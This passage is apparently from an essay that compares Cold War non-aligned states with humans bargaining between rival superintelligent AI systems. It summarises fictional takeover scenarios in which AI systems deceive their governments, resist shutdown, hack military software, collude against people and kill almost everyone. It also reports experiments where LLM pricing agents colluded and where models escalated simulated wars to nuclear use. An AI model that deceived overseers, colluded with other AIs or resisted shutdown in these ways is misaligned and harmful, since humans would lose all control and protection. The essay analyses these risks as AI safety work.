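Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat each one as a random quantity with an average and a spread. The table's first and last rows are their examples, with the units read as days. The middle row applies their method to a longer lag, with the same spreads as the last row.

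| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | almost 100% |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | about 75% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | about 0.3% |

Two more weeks of delay therefore make a single winner likely rather than very unlikely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that an attack would take less time than a defence and less time than the lag. Either condition is enough to produce a single winner, so they have reason to doubt that the world of several rivals they favour would last.

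The model may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the leading system attacks as soon as it can and that a successful attack is final. A leader unsure of success might wait. Laggards can also catch up by theft. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Chinese government hackers steal a leading American model.

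### What could people offer?

At first people would have a lot to offer, because they own the data centres, chip factories and power stations and command the armies. In the AI Futures Project scenario, a hostile system called Agent-4, which the United States has tried to shut down, contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and offers them technology and military help if they will run it on their computers. Washington responds by setting aside 15 per cent of America's AI computing power for governments that allow inspections of their data centres. This is a concession in the Cold War sense, because Washington would not have made it without a rival. Over a dozen governments, including those of India and Brazil, reject the American offer and use Agent-4 instead.

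Most of these assets are property, however, and a strong enough system could seize them. Like a superpower beside a weak neighbour, it would then offer the owners no more than it would lose by seizing the assets, unless its rival was prepared to defend the owners. Some governments put Agent-4 in charge of their weapons, and where they refuse, it hacks into the military software.

Human support is worth more when a system needs people to cooperate willingly, for example as engineers who keep a factory running or officials whose orders other people obey. That value would fall as machines learned to do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they depended on human labour and participation. If AI replaced both, people could lose influence without any system attacking them. The paper also quotes Critch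 and Russell's warning that firms under competitive pressure may prefer to deal with other fully automated firms because the deals go through faster. A human government that needed a month to consult its parliament would be an unattractive partner for the same reason.

How quickly this happens depends on technical progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stalled, people would keep their bargaining power for longer. Ethiopia's experience suggests they would otherwise lose it, since the United States hardly tried to stay there once Diego Garcia could do Kagnew's work.

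People might still be able to bargain after their labour had lost its value, by denying resources to one system or the other. If they could switch off or destroy a data centre, each system would have a reason to offer them concessions for keeping it from the other. But that ability would threaten both systems, so it would also give them a common interest in disarming people. Nehru's India had no comparable power to harm both Washington and Moscow.

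### Could the systems settle with each other?

Washington and Moscow would have saved money by agreeing not to compete, but each would have had to trust the other not to make a secret offer. AI systems might solve this problem. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies can trade, which means paying to bargain and enforce contracts, or merge, which creates management problems. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because they could build a third system to pursue the goals of both.

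AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the same forecasting group, describes how such a merger might work. The two sides jointly design a new system to carry out their agreement, then gradually replace their own systems with it while monitoring each other. Neither side has to trust the other's goodwill, because a side that cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete has to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's.

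In the story, the leading American and Chinese systems have different goals but agree to support each other against people. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so gains more control of the military. They then propose a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The governments believe Consensus-1 will serve America and China, but it serves the goals of the two systems and kills almost everyone in 2030.

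AI 2027 accepts that nobody today knows how to make a superintelligent system keep to a treaty. Combining the goals of two neural networks may also be very hard, since nobody can simply read the goals off and average them. Cheating could even be easier for software than for a state, because software can copy itself and hide.

However, the systems could shut people out with a much cruder bargain. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and a Chinese system stay loyal to each other because neither can seize power alone, and either would betray the other if that changed. Many human alliances have had little more than this holding them together, and this one lasts long enough to do people serious harm.

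The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, rejects the idea that powerful AI systems would inevitably collude. In an argument first published in an earlier technical report, he says that it depends largely on circumstances that people can arrange. Collusion is easier when:

- there are only a few systems, with similar histories and goals
- they can communicate freely
- they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do
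- it works even if some systems refuse to take part.

Collusion between AI systems is harder when there are many different systems with limited communication, when each makes one-off decisions, and when a single defector can ruin the plan. Drexler thinks developers would often want these conditions anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics give better answers.

Superintelligent rivals of the kind in AI 2027 would meet most of the conditions that make collusion easy. There might be only two or three of them, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and an agreement between the strongest would be enough. Drexler, by contrast, describes specialised systems whose roles and communications people still control, and people would have lost that control by the time they had to bargain like a weak state. His argument is therefore a good reason to prevent collusion early, but offers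 little reassurance about what would happen later.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues the opposite, that mutually hostile systems that are also hostile to people would still join forces against anyone who tried to play them off against each other. In the discussion, *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a commenter replies that systems that partly shared human goals would form a coalition around humanity, and the others might then form an opposing coalition. This reply is more hopeful, but it depends on some of the systems being friendly. That makes it closer to Israel's reliance on supporters in Congress than to Nasser's bargaining between two powers he could not trust.

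In the two scenarios where people survive, they also depend on a friendly AI system, which does most of the bargaining for them. In the gentler ending of AI 2027, an American system that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials gives a weaker Chinese system resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. In the 2026 scenario, a system that serves the United States gives three-quarters of space to two hostile systems that care little about Earth.

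### What experiments have found

Most experiments on collusion between AI agents have put language models in charge of prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Fish and colleagues that tested whether such agents would collude in repeated markets without being told to. Their GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions raised or lowered prices, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). The survey also covers an experiment in which AI-run firms choosing how much to produce divided the markets between them.

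*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents, meaning agents that valued future profits highly, set prices 22 per cent above the competitive benchmark. With a more recent commercial model, prices were 57 per cent above it. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did little to prevent collusion. But when the experimenters told two patient agents to avoid colluding, without explaining how, prices fell to 29 per cent below the benchmark.

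*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested agents in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. As Drexler would expect, sellers colluded more when they could message each other. GPT-4.1 also colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Regulatory oversight could reduce collusion, but urgency could keep prices coordinated even under oversight.

Customers in these markets are in a similar position to a poor country whose donors have stopped competing. The results show that AI agents can stop competing without merging or holding a grudge against the customer. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligent rivals. The agents were pursuing profit in a simple game with low stakes, and a single sentence could make them compete. A system with hostile goals would have no reason to obey that sentence. The experiments also didn't test whether a weak party could break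 up a cartel by offering one member a better deal, which is what people would have to do.

### Judging offers and enforcing them

When Moscow offered India a steel mill, twenty-five Indian experts studied the plans. People would find it much harder to judge a weapon design or a piece of software from an AI system far more intelligent than they were, though they might be able to count the medicines or machines it delivered. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, two rival systems spend a week testing each other for hostile goals, and human scientists still cannot be sure how to interpret the results. World leaders later accept a treaty because they think it is much narrower than it is. Some of the governments that relied on the hostile systems discover too late that those systems have betrayed them.

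Enforcement is an even bigger problem. Tito could enforce a bargain by threatening to deal with the other superpower, but humans would lose that threat if one AI system won or both reached a settlement. If a system had promised land or autonomy while it needed human help, keeping that promise would then depend entirely on its goodwill.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes bargaining with AI systems that already have hostile goals but still have at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. People would pay such a system to reveal its goals, stop sabotaging their work and help make later systems safe. The payment would go to a foundation that represented the system's interests. Most of it would stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

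The Cold War analogy can also be reversed, with an early AI system as the weak state that can support either people or a more powerful AI system that comes later. People have a considerable advantage because they can make an open offer now, while the later system does not yet exist to negotiate. Their main difficulty is convincing the early system that they will keep their word. Redwood Research suggests that keeping promises in smaller deals now would help. It expects that a system with a good chance of taking over would often ignore such an offer or want a large share of the future in return.

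*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that neither has to rely on a long-term promise. This approach might have helped Siad Barre, who expelled the Soviets without a firm American offer.

### What would make conquest costly?

Invading a weak state during the Cold War risked a nuclear crisis, local resistance and condemnation from other governments. These risks did not prevent the invasion of Afghanistan, but they made invasion less attractive than aid in most places. Deterrence between AI systems would protect people only if at least one system treated an attack on them as an attack on itself. It would have a reason to do so as long as it needed something those people controlled.

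People might keep their own nuclear weapons. In the 2026 scenario, the hostile systems never manage to break into any country's nuclear command. But they are more willing than most human leaders to risk destruction, because they expect to become irrelevant if they wait and to gain whole galaxies if they win. A system that reasoned this way would be hard to deter.

Rivalry between the systems could also be dangerous for bystanders. The newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats* reports an experiment in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fought each other in simulated wars. They used at least tactical nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The games were designed to escalate and nobody could die in them, so this is weak evidence about a real crisis, but it does suggest that AI systems will not always settle peacefully.

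Humans might rely on law where non-aligned states relied on sovereignty. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Dai quotes in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, compares people in a world of far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. They would have few useful skills, so they would mainly want their neighbours to respect property. If robots used the same laws to keep peace among themselves, robbing people would weaken rules that the robots needed. The Organisation of African Unity protected its members' borders for a similar reason.

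Dai objects that systems able to merge would not need laws to keep peace among themselves. Even systems that stayed separate could exclude people from their rules. In the 1880s, European governments negotiated with each other over Africa while ignoring the sovereignty of most Africans. Hanson's argument is strongest if there are many independent systems and people's property is hard to separate from the systems' property.

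### Governments choosing between American and Chinese AI

The closest existing case is governments choosing between American and Chinese AI. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* (2026) urges Washington to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced computing and to speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. It notes that many in Congress and the Trump administration also want to export American AI. A supplier that cares which country's AI other governments use has a reason to offer them good terms, much as Moscow offered good terms on steel mills.

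A government could use a Chinese offer to bargain with an American company for lower prices or a local data centre. If a Chinese developer has published a model for anyone to download, the government can keep using it even after relations with Beijing break down. Egypt could not do the same with its MiGs once the spare parts stopped coming. But Anthropic wants to stop China from catching up, partly to avoid "a destabilizing neck-and-neck race". If American policy achieved this, other governments would have a weaker alternative to American models and probably less leverage.

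These negotiations are still between human governments and companies, which need customers, care about their reputations, and can usually understand what the other side is offering. A government that got cheaper computing this way would show that it could bargain with Washington or Beijing, but the AI models would only be the goods for sale.
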